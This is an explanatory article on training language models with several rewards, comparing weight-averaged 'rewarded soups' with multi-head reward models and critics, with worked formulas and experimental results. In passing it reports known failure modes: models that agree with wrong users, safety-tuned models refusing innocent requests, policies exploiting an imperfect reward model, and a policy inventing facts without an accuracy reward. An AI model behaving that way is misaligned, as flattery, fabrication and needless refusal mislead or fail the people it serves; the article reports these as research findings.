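# Combining language models trained on different rewards: averaging their weights or keeping separate reward and value heads

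## Training one language model on several rewards

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and gives each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) a probability. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains by reward, a rule like this for choosing the next step is called a policy. Developers first train the network to predict text from the web, then train it further on how it answers people. In much of this second stage, another model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

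People want an answer to be helpful, harmless, true and often short, but improving it on one of these criteria can make it worse on another. Some researchers train a separate model for each criterion and average the models' weights. Others train one model but keep a separate score, or a separate prediction of the score, for each criterion, and balance these during training or while the model generates text.

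### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) divides reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) into three steps. The first produces a starting model. A model trained only on web text continues whatever text it is given, so it may follow a question about the capital of France with one about the capital of Germany. Developers therefore train it on examples of questions with good answers until it answers questions in the same way.

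The second step produces a reward model. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick one. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number r, and training fits that number to the choices through the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(people prefer A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two answers with equal scores each get half of the choices, and an answer that scores one point higher than another gets about 73% of them. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these predictions, so only the differences between scores matter.

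In the third step the policy writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to maximise

average reward − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model)

The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence term measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving. Developers include this penalty because the reward model only approximates what people want, and without it the policy will eventually produce text that scores well but reads badly.

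The classic algorithm for the third step is proximal policy optimization (PPO). Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* that ordinary RLHF assigns the whole score to the last token and zero to every earlier one, so the score doesn't show which tokens earned it. To address this, PPO trains a second network, the critic or value function, to read a partly written answer and predict the reward still to come. A token's advantage is how much better the outcome was than the critic predicted. In an example from Lambert, the final reward is 0.73 and the critic's forecast rises from 0.45 to 0.73 over the course of the answer. In the simplest calculation, the first token then has an advantage of 0.28 and the last has an advantage of zero, because the forecast by then equals the final reward. Training raises the probability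 of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one.

Most implementations use a smoother estimate. Without discounting, which RLHF rarely uses, it reads

A_t = δ_t + κ·δ_(t+1) + κ²·δ_(t+2) + …, where δ_t = r_t + V(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t)

Here V(s_t) is the critic's forecast just before token t, and r_t is the reward on that token minus the KL penalty. The decay parameter κ ranges from 0 to 1. When κ is 0, only the change in the forecast over a single token counts. When κ is 1, the intermediate forecasts cancel out, leaving the reward received minus the forecast, which is 0.28 in the example. PPO also limits the size of each update. With a 20% limit, a token that had a probability of 0.10 when the policy generated it gets no further upward push from that batch once its probability passes 0.12.

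Some training methods have no critic. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced, samples several answers to each prompt, compares each answer's reward with the group average, and gives every token in an answer the same advantage.

### One question, two rewards

Suppose a user has run out of blood-pressure tablets and asks how many of a neighbour's tablets, which are a different kind, to take instead. A policy can answer fully by giving a number, or it can refuse. It can also answer with care by explaining that doses of different drugs are not equivalent, listing the symptoms that call for a doctor, and mentioning that a pharmacist may be able to supply a few days' worth of tablets.

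If annotators split evenly between the full answer and the refusal, the Bradley-Terry fit gives both the same score, even though the full answer is useful but dangerous and the refusal is safe but useless. Two answers that differ only by a comma would also get equal scores. A 60–40 split in favour of the full answer would produce a gap of about 0.4, so training would treat a serious disagreement as a mild preference.

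Disagreements over which behavior to reward are common. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) cites one group of researchers who stressed harmlessness and another who asked for helpful answers that do not evade the question. Focusing too heavily on either goal causes known problems. *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models* (Paunova, 2025) lists models trained purely for helpfulness that agree with users who are wrong, and safety-focused models that refuse innocent requests.

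Two reward models keep the conflict in view. Take made-up scores from 0 to 10, with helpfulness first: the full answer gets (9, 1) and the refusal (1, 9). To train on both, somebody has to choose preference weights w, non-negative numbers that sum to one and fix how much each reward counts. Scalarised training then runs ordinary RLHF on the weighted sum:

R = w_help · R_help + w_harm · R_harm

At equal weights both answers score 5, so they tie again, but a developer can now see where the tie came from and change the weights. Giving two Bradley-Terry models equal weight does not necessarily mean showing equal concern for the two criteria. A one-point gap between two answers' scores measures how predictably annotators chose one over the other, not how much was at stake in the choice.

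Each choice of reward weights w needs its own training run. Rame and colleagues object to the amount of computation this takes. They also quote an older warning that small changes in preference can produce large changes in the best policy, which calls for a fine grid of weights. A grid in steps of 0.1 requires 11 runs for two rewards, 66 for three and 286 for four. Papers call scalarised training MORL (multi-objective reinforcement learning) or MORLHF (multi-objective reinforcement learning from human feedback), though Paunova uses MORLHF to mean a single model that takes w as an input.

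### The Pareto front and its dents

Under the definition used in *MOCHA* (2026), one policy dominates another if it scores at least as well on every reward and better on at least one. The Pareto front consists of the policies that no other policy dominates. Suppose three policies each always give one kind of answer to the tablet question. The full-answer policy scores (9, 1), the refusing policy scores (1, 9), and the careful policy falls somewhere between. The careful policy's exact position matters, so the table shows two alternatives, one where it handles such questions well and one where it hedges so much that both reward models score it low.

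| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted score at w_help = 0.2 | at 0.5 | at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 9 | 1 | 2.6 | 5 | 7.4 |
| Refusal | 1 | 9 | 7.4 | 5 | 2.6 |
| Careful, done well | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Careful, done clumsily | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

When the set includes the well-made careful policy, the weighted sum works as hoped. Refusal scores highest when helpfulness has little weight, the careful policy when that weight is between 0.25 and 0.75, and the full answer when it is high.

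If the clumsy version replaces the careful answer, it never wins. It is still on the front, because it is safer than the full answer and more helpful than the refusal. But it scores 4 at every setting of w, while the better of the two extremes scores at least 5. As w_help passes 0.5, the winner switches directly from the refusal to the full answer. On a graph, (4, 4) lies in a dent in the front, below the straight line that joins the extremes. Policies with equal weighted scores lie on a straight line, and changing w only tilts that line. The line for the highest achievable score therefore always touches at least one of the extremes and never passes through (4, 4).

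*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) describes missing solutions in the non-convex parts of the Pareto front as a general limit of weighted sums. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) found the same problem in a small discrete environment, where a learner run with 11 different weight settings still missed some of these solutions.

Other formulas can select a policy that lies in a dent. Chebyshev scalarisation picks the policy whose worst weighted shortfall from an ideal point is smallest. With the ideal at (10, 10) and equal weights, that shortfall is 4.5 for both the full answer and the refusal and 3 for the clumsy careful policy, so the clumsy careful policy is picked. Training with such formulas is harder because a critic relies on rewards adding up token by token, and *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* (2024) notes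 that non-linear scores break that additivity. Results so far are discouraging. The Chebyshev learner in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* also lost solutions that it had found, and *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a non-linear variant of PPO whose estimates became too noisy for the clipping to control.

Dents may occur less often than the textbook picture suggests. *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* relies on a result that the attainable average scores have no dents if every stationary policy is allowed, including random ones. In the tablet example, a policy that tosses a coin between the full answer and the refusal averages (5, 5), which beats (4, 4) on both rewards. This improves only the average, since each user still gets either a dangerous number or nothing. A real training run also can't reach every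 policy, so Rame and colleagues define the front relative to what a given training procedure can attain.

Researchers often compare whole fronts by their hypervolume, which is the area (or volume, with more than two rewards) between the front and a reference point. Measured from (0, 0), the two extremes alone cover 17 units. Adding the clumsy careful policy raises this to 26, so a policy that no weighted sum would select can still increase the hypervolume. With the well-made policy, the total is 53. But that policy covers 49 on its own, so a method can achieve a high hypervolume while offering almost no choice. *LEMUR* (2026) also reports sparsity, which measures how evenly the policies spread out, and warns that it makes a front that has collapsed to a single point look better than it is. Rame and colleagues instead measure the area between the front and an ideal point, so lower is better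 in their results.

### Two kinds of "multi-head reward critic"

The phrase "multi-head reward critic" can refer to either a reward model or a critic with several heads, which are small output layers on top of a larger shared network. A multi-head reward model scores existing text, with one head for each criterion. In Paunova's description, developers train each head on preference data for its own objective. A multi-head critic takes an unfinished answer and predicts the remaining reward for each criterion. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a version of PPO with such a critic, which yields one advantage per objective at every step.

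In the tablets example, suppose the policy has written only its first sentence, a plain warning to leave the neighbour's medicine alone. A reward model for whole answers has nothing to score yet. One that grades segments, like those of Wu and colleagues, can rate the sentence as safe but so far not very useful. A critic's output depends on what the policy usually writes next. If the current policy tends to go on to mention the pharmacist, the helpfulness head should predict a good deal of reward. If later training produces a policy that stops after the warning, that prediction has to fall, while the reward model's score for the sentence stays the same. This is why developers can train a reward model once, on a fixed set of human choices, but must keep retraining a critic on the policy's current output.

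A system can have several rewards without several critic heads. Wu and colleagues use a separate reward model for each type of error, add up the weighted scores, and train a single-output critic on the total. For fixed weights w, the weighted sum of a multi-head critic's predictions estimates the same quantity as that single output.

### Where the criteria can come together

Developers can combine rewards by training one policy per reward from a shared starting model, then averaging the policies' corresponding weights. Rame and colleagues call the result a rewarded soup. Similar merging has been used in commercial models. Lambert mentions Cohere's Command A, which merges models specialized in different skills.

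Rewards can be combined in the training signal. Scalarised training adds up the rewards, while a multi-head critic lets developers weight the advantages instead. Lambert describes a newer recipe that also combines them in the training signal, in which laboratories train a group of specialist models (nine for Kimi K3) and then have a single student model learn from all of them.

*One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts the preference weights in the model's input, before the prompt, and trains one policy to answer accordingly. According to the paper, scalarised training needs a model for every preference, averaging model weights needs one for every reward, and this method needs one in total.

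Finally, developers can combine scores while the policy generates text, without changing its parameters. The simplest method samples several complete answers, grades each with the reward models and keeps the one with the highest weighted total. A multi-head reward model is enough for this. Steering the answer token by token requires a critic, which estimates from an unfinished answer how the complete one will score.

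## The case for averaging weights

With scalarised training, developers choose the preference weights w before seeing any of the resulting models. Rame and colleagues want to choose w afterwards, and much of their case for averaging model weights follows from that.

Some of the reasons Rame and colleagues give for averaging weights concern who chooses the trade-off between rewards. If engineers fix it before training, they have to guess what users will want, and the finished model reflects that guess. The ratings behind the reward models don't remove the guesswork. Rame and colleagues repeat a warning that these ratings express the expectations of a small number of crowdworkers, mostly in the United States. Averaging weights leaves the trade-off open until after training, so the people it affects can compare several models before they agree on one, and they can change their minds later without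 retraining.

Averaging also takes only one training run per reward, so four rewards take 4 runs instead of the 286 needed to cover a grid of reward weightings with steps of 0.1. Adding a fifth reward takes one more run. The runs don't have to exchange any data, so separate teams can do them on separate machines. Rame and colleagues add that training on a sum of rewards is difficult because two rewards can pull the parameters in opposite directions, or one can vary so much more than the other that it dominates the updates. Training with the exact reward weights a user wants may then fail to give the best model for that user.

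### How to make a rewarded soup

The method starts from one language model that already follows instructions.

1. Developers make a copy for each of the N rewards and train each copy on its own reward alone, with the same algorithm and settings. This gives N sets of parameters, θ_1 to θ_N.
2. They choose interpolation coefficients λ and average the copies parameter by parameter: θ_λ = λ_1·θ_1 + … + λ_N·θ_N.
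3. They repeat step 2 for many values of λ, score each averaged model on validation prompts, and keep the one that does best on whatever the user cares about.

In the tablet example, one copy might learn to give full answers and the other to refuse. If a parameter ends up at 0.30 in the first copy and 0.10 in the second, a soup with λ = (0.75, 0.25) sets it to 0.25. The billions of other parameters are averaged the same way. The soup is a single network of the original size, so it takes no more compute to run than either copy.

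Step 3 involves no training, but it takes some computation because every candidate has to write answers. The score used to pick the winner can be one that no copy was trained on, such as ratings from the pharmacists who will use the model. A user who already knows w can skip the search and set λ = w. In tests on image captions, Rame and colleagues found that both ways of choosing λ came close to optimal.

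### The two hypotheses behind it

Averaging the weights of two good networks is not guaranteed to produce a good network. A network passes its input through many layers with non-linear steps in between, so parameters halfway between two well-trained sets could produce nonsense. Rame and colleagues state two conditions that must hold for averaging to work, which they call working hypotheses because the evidence for them is mainly experimental.

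The first is linear mode connectivity. Write R_k(θ) for the average score on reward k of the policy with parameters θ. Then for every λ and every reward k,

R_k(λ_1·θ_1 + … + λ_N·θ_N) ≥ λ_1·R_k(θ_1) + … + λ_N·R_k(θ_N)

Earlier researchers had defined this property for supervised learning, with a single measure such as accuracy. Rame and colleagues extend it to reinforcement learning with several rewards. In the tablet example, the property requires an even mix of the full-answer policy (9, 1) and the refusing policy (1, 9) to score at least 5 on both rewards. A soup that gave the clumsy answer, which scores (4, 4), would not meet this requirement.

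The second hypothesis is that the soups cover the Pareto front, meaning that for every combination of scores on the front, some λ gives a soup with those scores. This is much stronger than the first hypothesis, which an even mix at (5, 5) satisfies. If the same training procedure can also produce the well-made careful policy at (7, 7), the second hypothesis fails unless some soup also reaches (7, 7).

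If the second hypothesis holds, then for any user whose preferences are a weighted sum of the rewards, some soup is the best attainable policy (Lemma 1). The proof starts with the policy that has the highest weighted score for that user. No other policy can dominate it, because if every weight is above zero, a dominating policy would have a higher weighted score. The policy is therefore on the front, and by hypothesis some soup has the same scores. The lemma doesn't give the λ to use, and it doesn't cover users whose preferences are not a weighted sum.

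Both hypotheses depend on the shared starting model. Two networks trained from scratch can learn the same behaviour with their neurons in a different order, in which case averaging them mixes parameters that have unrelated functions. Rame and colleagues note that linear mode connectivity fails for such networks. Copies of one pretrained model start with their neurons in the same order, and pretraining keeps them from drifting far apart during further training. Rame and colleagues also mention earlier work suggesting that averaging works better in larger networks.

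### The quadratic case

Near its peak, a smooth curve looks like a parabola. If the trained copies stay close together, it is therefore reasonable to approximate each reward by

R_i(θ) = R_i(θ_i) − η_i·‖θ − θ_i‖²

where θ_i is the point at which reward i is highest, ‖θ − θ_i‖ is the distance from that point, and the curvature η_i says how steeply the reward falls as the parameters move away. Suppose that each training run has reached its peak. The weighted sum of the rewards is highest where its slope is zero:

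Σ w_i·η_i·(θ − θ_i) = 0, which gives θ = Σ w_i·η_i·θ_i / Σ w_i·η_i

The solution is a weighted average of the trained copies, with each λ_i proportional to w_i·η_i. So when rewards have this shape, the best policy for every w is a soup (Lemma 2). Setting λ = w gives this soup only if the curvatures are equal. If a user weighs helpfulness and harmlessness equally but the harmlessness reward falls off three times as steeply, the best soup has λ = 1/4 for the helpful copy and 3/4 for the harmless one.

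One curvature per reward is a big simplification, since some parameters will matter much more to helpfulness and others to harmlessness. For Lemma 3, Rame and colleagues take two rewards and give every parameter j its own curvature for each, η_1^j and η_2^j. Let w be the weight on the second reward and 1 − w the weight on the first. The best position for parameter j is now a mix of its two trained values, with this share coming from the second copy:

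λ^j = w·η_2^j / ((1 − w)·η_1^j + w·η_2^j)

The ideal share differs from parameter to parameter, but a soup has to use one λ for all of them. How much reward this loses depends on M, the largest ratio between any single parameter's curvatures under the two rewards, with the larger curvature divided by the smaller. If M = 2, no parameter's curvature under one reward is more than twice its curvature under the other. A soup loses nothing when M = 1, because the two rewards then have identical curvatures.

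Let Δ_1 be the amount of reward 1 lost by switching from the first copy to the second, and Δ_2 the amount of reward 2 lost by switching the other way. The best soup then falls short of the best possible policy by at most

w²·(1 − w)²·(M·Δ_1 − Δ_2)·(M·Δ_2 − Δ_1) / { [w·(1 − w)·(M − 1)² + M] · [(1 − w)·Δ_1 + w·Δ_2] }

For equal weights and Δ_1 = Δ_2 = 1, this simplifies to ¼·((M − 1)/(M + 1))². Suppose each copy scores 1 on its own reward and 0 on the other. The best soup, the even mix, scores 0.75 on both rewards, because a parabola that drops by 1 over the whole distance drops by only a quarter by the halfway point. For M = 2, the shortfall is at most 0.028, so no policy can have a weighted score above 0.778. For M = 10, the limit is 0.167, so the best policy could score up to 0.917.

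A tiny network can explain the missing 0.167. Suppose the two copies differ in two parameters, by the same distance in each. The first parameter matters ten times as much to helpfulness as to harmlessness, and the second is the other way round. The best policy moves the first parameter ten elevenths of the way towards the helpful copy and the second ten elevenths of the way towards the harmless copy, which gives 0.917 on both rewards. A soup has to move both parameters the same fraction of the way from one copy to the other, so it gets 0.75 on both.

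The 0.75 in this result is encouraging because it doesn't depend on M and is well above the 0.5 that linear mode connectivity requires. The bound is less useful for a real language model because M is a maximum over billions of parameters. One lopsided parameter can make M huge, and the bound then approaches 0.25. The lemma also leaves out interactions between parameters and assumes that each run has reached the peak of its reward, but developers add a KL penalty partly to stop training short of that peak.

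### The experiments of 2023

Rame and colleagues ran their main language tests on LLaMA-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023. They started from a version already trained to follow instructions and trained it further with PPO, using low-rank adapters (LoRA) to save memory. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to add to them. The training answers were only 16 to 32 tokens long, roughly a sentence.

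The most thorough comparisons were on summaries. One reward model scored a summary's completeness and the other its faithfulness to the article. One copy of the language model was trained on each reward, λ was moved from 0 to 1 in small steps, and the resulting front was compared with a series of scalarised runs with different w. For a Reuters story about mobs in Malawi, the copy trained on completeness wrote that vigilantes had been killing people they suspected of being vampires, and that the United Nations and the US embassy had declared no-go zones. The copy trained on faithfulness wrote only that vigilante violence had caused widespread panic and death. Summaries from the soups in between lost these details one by one but stayed grammatical.

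The soups' front lay above the straight line between the two copies, as the first hypothesis predicts. The paper tests the second hypothesis by comparing hypervolumes (lower is better here). Scalarised training did better on the Reuters articles, with 0.340 against 0.367 for the soups, while the soups did slightly better on Reddit posts, with 1.176 against 1.186. These results are close for a method that needed two training runs, but these are the only two language tasks on which the paper compares whole fronts.

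For answers to technical questions, film reviews and a general assistant, Rame and colleagues compared the soups with a single scalarised run that weighted the rewards equally. That run landed on or near the soups' front. The rewards in these tasks barely conflict. Most came from a family of reward models that differ in architecture and training but all judge whether an answer is adequate. This also limits what the test with four rewards can show. Rame and colleagues trained four copies of the assistant, each on a different reward model from this family, and averaged the copies' weights with λ = ¼ each. They take the result, shown in a chart without a table of scores, as a sign that soups can balance more than two rewards. The test would have been harder if the four rewards had measured different things.

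A longer training run might push the copies too far apart to average. The paper tests this by doubling the length of training for news summaries (from two passes through the data to four) and for image captions (from six to twelve), and plotting the front at several points during training. The soups kept working in both cases.

They also tested soups outside language. On image captions, soups and scalarised training had the same hypervolume, 0.140, when the rewards were two standard measures of overlap with human captions. Soups beat the scalarised runs for image generation with two models of aesthetic taste. For a simulated walking robot, a scalarised run at equal weights did slightly better than the soups. For finding objects in pictures, they trained separate copies for small, medium and large objects, but the even average of the three performed only about as well as the model they had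 started from. Scalarised training did no better.

One of the captioning tests counts against a strict reading of the second hypothesis. Adding a third model, from a scalarised run at equal weights, improved the front, so the original soups hadn't covered it completely. The paper acknowledges this and suggests that a developer who has the compute for a few extra runs might place scalarised models between copies that have drifted too far apart. It also acknowledges that soups will probably do worse when the rewards are fully opposed.

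### How far reinforcement learning moves the weights

The quadratic argument works only if the copies stay close to each other. The same is true of the paper's other explanation, that averaging the weights of close models is almost the same as averaging their predictions. Researchers have since measured how much reinforcement learning changes a language model.

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models from before and after reinforcement learning. This training left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the parameters unchanged, and the changed parameters were spread over nearly all the layers. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example answers, left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

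How much training changes a model's parameters depends largely on whether the training text is like what the model would write. In reinforcement learning, the policy usually trains on answers it has just written, and making a likely answer somewhat more likely takes little change. Supervised training on a model's own best answers left about 90% of the parameters unchanged. Direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model, left only about 7% unchanged when the pairs were unlike anything the model would write. The KL penalty, which exists to keep the policy near its starting point, had much less effect; when Mukherjee and colleagues trained a model with and without it, 69.8% and 68.8% of the parameters stayed the same, respectively.

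These percentages partly reflect how computers store numbers. Most language models use a format called bfloat16, which keeps two or three significant digits. Near 0.01, the numbers it can represent are about 0.00006 apart, so rounding erases any change smaller than half that. According to *The Path Not Taken* (2025), this rounding makes the changes look sparser than they are, but it doesn't explain why reinforcement learning tends to change some parameters more than others. Many training systems keep a more precise copy of the weights. As *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains, small updates add up in that copy until they are large enough to change the bfloat16 weights.

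Counting changed parameters doesn't tell us how far a model has moved, since a few parameters could move a long way. Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the distance in *Enough is as good as a feast*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics, coding and instruction-following, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with GRPO. The supervised models ended up 4.83 to 7.75 units from the starting model and the GRPO models 0.64 to 0.78 units, roughly a tenth as far. Supervised training on the model's own accepted answers moved it 1.70 to 2.36 units, so the source of the text accounts for only part of the difference.

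Ren and colleagues trace much of the rest to the advantage, which multiplies every update in reinforcement learning. On any prompt, the average size of the advantage can't exceed the standard deviation of the reward. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, that standard deviation is 0.5 when the policy gets half its attempts right and about 0.1 when it gets 99% right. So the updates shrink as the policy improves. Supervised training lacks this limit and keeps pushing the model towards the example answers at full strength.

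These findings make it more plausible that copies trained on different rewards stay close enough for their weights to be averaged, but they don't measure rewarded soups directly. Mukherjee and colleagues studied training that could change every parameter. They found that the changes were sparse but nearly full rank, so they couldn't be expressed as the small, low-rank corrections that LoRA uses. The 2023 soups were trained with LoRA, which allows only such corrections.

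### What happens when people merge such models

Plain averaging is the simplest of several ways to merge models. Most of the others start from the change that training made to each parameter. Researchers call the full list of these changes a task vector. The table shows how four methods merge one parameter that training changed by different amounts in two models.

| Method | Rule for each parameter | Changes of +0.6 and −0.2 | Changes of +0.6 and 0 |
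|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | Take the mean of the changes | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| Task arithmetic | Add the changes and multiply by a chosen factor (here 1) | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| TIES | Drop the smallest changes, let the larger total decide the sign, and average the changes that have that sign | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Fisher-weighted merging | Take a mean weighted by how sensitive each model's predictions are to the parameter (here the second model is three times as sensitive) | 0 | +0.15 |

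Another method, DARE, drops changes at random and scales up the rest to compensate. Fisher weighting is the closest to the approach Lemma 3 supports, because it gives each parameter its own mixing share. Rame and colleagues suggest combining Fisher weighting with soups, but say the main obstacle is the difficulty of calculating the sensitivities for billions of parameters.

The last column of the table shows a weakness of plain averaging. When only one of N models has changed a parameter, averaging cuts that change to 1/N of its size. Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026) call this signal dilution in *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*. They studied three models that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning from the same 7-billion-parameter base: one for coding, one for using software tools and one for remembering long documents. The coding model had changed 3.2% of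 its parameters, the tool model 46.2% and the memory model 54.3%. In both the tool and memory models, over 40% of the changed parameters were ones that neither of the other two models had changed. When the researchers cut these changes to a third of their size, as averaging three models would, each model's performance on its own task dropped sharply.

The model that Yuan and colleagues merged by task arithmetic still beat the mean of the three specialists, the comparison used in linear mode connectivity, on ten of the twelve tests they report. It averaged 58.3 over all twelve, against 57.8 for the best specialist. TIES averaged 60.0, and the researchers' own method, which preserves or slightly enlarges the changes that only one model made, averaged 66.6. Fisher weighting scored lowest of the merging methods, at 52.2. It relies on how sensitive a model's predictions are to a parameter, which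 may be a poor guide to how much the parameter matters for a given skill.

Ren and colleagues merged their models in pairs and measured how much of its own skill each one kept. With plain averaging, models trained by reinforcement learning lost a mean of 17%, against 22% for supervised models. With TIES the gap was much wider, 7.1% against 19%. Most of the 17% came from logic puzzles, where the score fell from 85.2 to 37.8. On the other four tasks, the models trained by reinforcement learning lost between 2% and 6% with plain averaging. Even the puzzle result doesn't necessarily contradict linear mode connectivity, because the puzzle specialist was averaged with a model that may hardly be able to solve the puzzles.

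The researchers also moved a trained model's parameters the same distance in two directions, one random and one towards the merged model. Random changes did little harm to models trained with either supervised learning or reinforcement learning. Moving towards the merged model hurt the supervised models but left the reinforcement learning models almost as good as before. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning on one task mostly doesn't change what a model needs for another task.

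Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) came to the opposite conclusion in *Sparsity Curse*. They took three published 7-billion-parameter models that different groups had trained from the same base on mathematics problems, with a program to check the answers. For every pair, the plain average of the weights scored below the mean of the two parents' scores, by 3 to 9 percentage points on a set of school-level problems and by 12 to 18 points on a harder set. If accuracy is the reward, linear mode connectivity failed for all three pairs. A pair of supervised models gained 8 and 13 points in the same comparison. Averaging also hurt performance when the parents were trained on different subjects. A smaller mathematics model and a coding model each solved about a third of the problems on a coding test, but the model made by averaging their weights solved 15%.

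Dilution can't fully explain these failures. If averaging had only weakened the changes, the merged 7-billion-parameter models should have scored between the base model and the specialists. They scored below the base model on both sets of problems, which suggests that the two sets of changes interfered with each other. Wu, Li and colleagues found that the changes pointed in nearly unrelated directions, and they think each training run had found its own fragile shortcut. This is a problem for advocates of averaging, because Rame and colleagues repeat the speculation that unrelated directions let models combine without interference.

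The disagreement may come partly from how the researchers got their models. Ren and colleagues trained all of theirs in one controlled study, while Wu, Li and colleagues used models that other groups had published, trained with different algorithms and data, and say that models suitable for a controlled comparison were hard to find. Rewarded soups are closer to Ren and colleagues' setup, because the copies differ only in their reward. But both groups used rewards that a program can check, and the learned reward models used in RLHF may change the weights differently.

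A developer with two trained copies can test the first hypothesis directly, without further training, by scoring the even mix on both rewards and comparing the results with the two copies' mean scores. Testing the second hypothesis takes more compute, because it requires at least one scalarised run to compare with the soup.

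## The case for separate reward and value heads during training

A rewarded soup combines criteria only after training. The alternative is to train a single policy on all of them at once. Its advocates argue that the policy learns more when the training signal shows which criteria each part of an answer met or failed.

### Three reward models and one critic

Wu and colleagues made an early version of this argument in 2023. They trained a small language model to answer factual questions in a paragraph, using passages supplied with each question. Annotators marked three kinds of error in its answers: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text; false or unverifiable statements; and missing information. Two annotators rarely agreed on where an error began and ended, but they agreed fairly well on whether a clause was irrelevant or a sentence was false. The researchers therefore trained one reward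 model to judge the relevance of each sub-sentence (text between commas or semicolons), another to judge the accuracy of each sentence, and a third to judge the completeness of the whole answer.

The relevance and accuracy models return +1 for a segment without an error and −1 for one with an error. The completeness model returns a score fitted to pairs of answers, like an ordinary reward model. PPO then receives this reward at each token:

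r_t = Σ_k w_k · R_k(segment ending at token t) − β · log(P(token t) / P_start(token t))

R_k counts as zero unless one of its segments ends at token t. The last term is the KL penalty for a single token, which compares the token's probability under the policy with its probability under the starting model.

Wu and colleagues illustrate this with the question of whether water boils faster at high altitudes. The answer starts with the claim that it takes longer, which the accuracy model marks as false, followed by the correct explanation that water boils at a lower temperature there. With weights of 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for accuracy and 0.3 for completeness, and leaving out the KL penalty, the first sentence gets a reward of 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 and the second gets 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.1. Correcting the false sentence would raise the total from 0.9 to 1.9, and the whole gain would appear at the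 end of that sentence. In the same example, an ordinary reward model gives the whole answer a single score of −0.35.

In a human evaluation on 200 questions, annotators preferred this model to one trained with ordinary RLHF in 30.5% of cases, preferred the ordinary model in 24.5%, and called the rest ties. That gap, 61 wins to 49, could easily be due to chance. The results for individual criteria were clearer. Annotators found the new model's answers more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, and found that they contained fewer factual errors and less irrelevant text. The ordinary RLHF model had produced more irrelevant text than the model it was trained from.

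Some of these gains come from placing rewards within the answer rather than from separating the criteria. Wu and colleagues tested placement alone on toxic language, where they had only one criterion. Scoring every sentence reduced the worst toxicity among four sampled answers to 0.081, compared with 0.130 when they scored only the whole answer. The accuracy of the reward models is better evidence for separation. The completeness model predicted 70.9% of annotators' comparisons correctly, while the overall preference model predicted 57.2%. People seem to judge answers more consistently when they know which criterion to apply.

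Removing one reward model at a time shows how strongly the criteria conflict. In the table, relevance and accuracy are the shares of segments that the reward models classified as error-free, and completeness is an average score.

| Reward models used | Relevance | Accuracy | Completeness | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 102 |
| Without relevance | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 179 |
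| Without accuracy | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 78 |
| Without completeness | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 94 |

Without the relevance model, the policy copied long stretches of the source passages. Without the accuracy model, it answered directly, ignored the passages and invented facts.

Changing the weights had a similar but milder effect. With relevance weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 and the other weights fixed, answers had mean lengths of about 75, 99 and 110. The longest answers were the most accurate and complete, and the shortest were the most relevant. Developers could therefore choose a style, but each setting needed its own training run, as in any scalarised training. Using three reward models instead of one added only about 1% to the training time.

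### One forecast per reward

Wu and colleagues add up the rewards before passing them to the critic. With equal weights, such a critic would predict the same value on the tablet question whether the policy was about to give the full answer or refuse. A multi-head critic predicts each reward separately, so its predictions would differ between the two cases.

Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*, write out the calculation for robots. It works the same way for a language model with K rewards:

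1. Each token receives K rewards, r_(t,1) to r_(t,K). Most are zero if the reward models score only complete answers.
2. The critic reads the text so far and makes K forecasts, V_1(s_t) to V_K(s_t). Training reduces the sum of the heads' squared errors.
3. Each head has its own one-token change in forecast, δ_(t,k) = r_(t,k) + γ·V_k(s_(t+1)) − V_k(s_t). The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, and is usually 1 in RLHF.
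4. Each head has its own advantage, A_(t,k) = δ_(t,k) + γκ·δ_(t+1,k) + (γκ)²·δ_(t+2,k) + …
5. In the simplest version, PPO uses the weighted sum Σ_k w_k·A_(t,k) as the token's advantage.

For fixed weights, this sum equals the advantage that an ordinary critic would compute. Let R_t = Σ_k w_k·r_(t,k) be the summed reward and V_w = Σ_k w_k·V_k the summed forecast. Then

Σ_k w_k·δ_(t,k) = R_t + γ·V_w(s_(t+1)) − V_w(s_t)

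The right-hand side is the change that a single critic with forecast V_w would find for the reward R_t. Step 4 adds up these changes with the same coefficients for every head, so

Σ_k w_k·A_(t,k) = the advantage of R under the critic V_w

Developers can include the KL penalty by subtracting it from every reward. It then appears exactly once in the weighted sum, because the weights add up to one.

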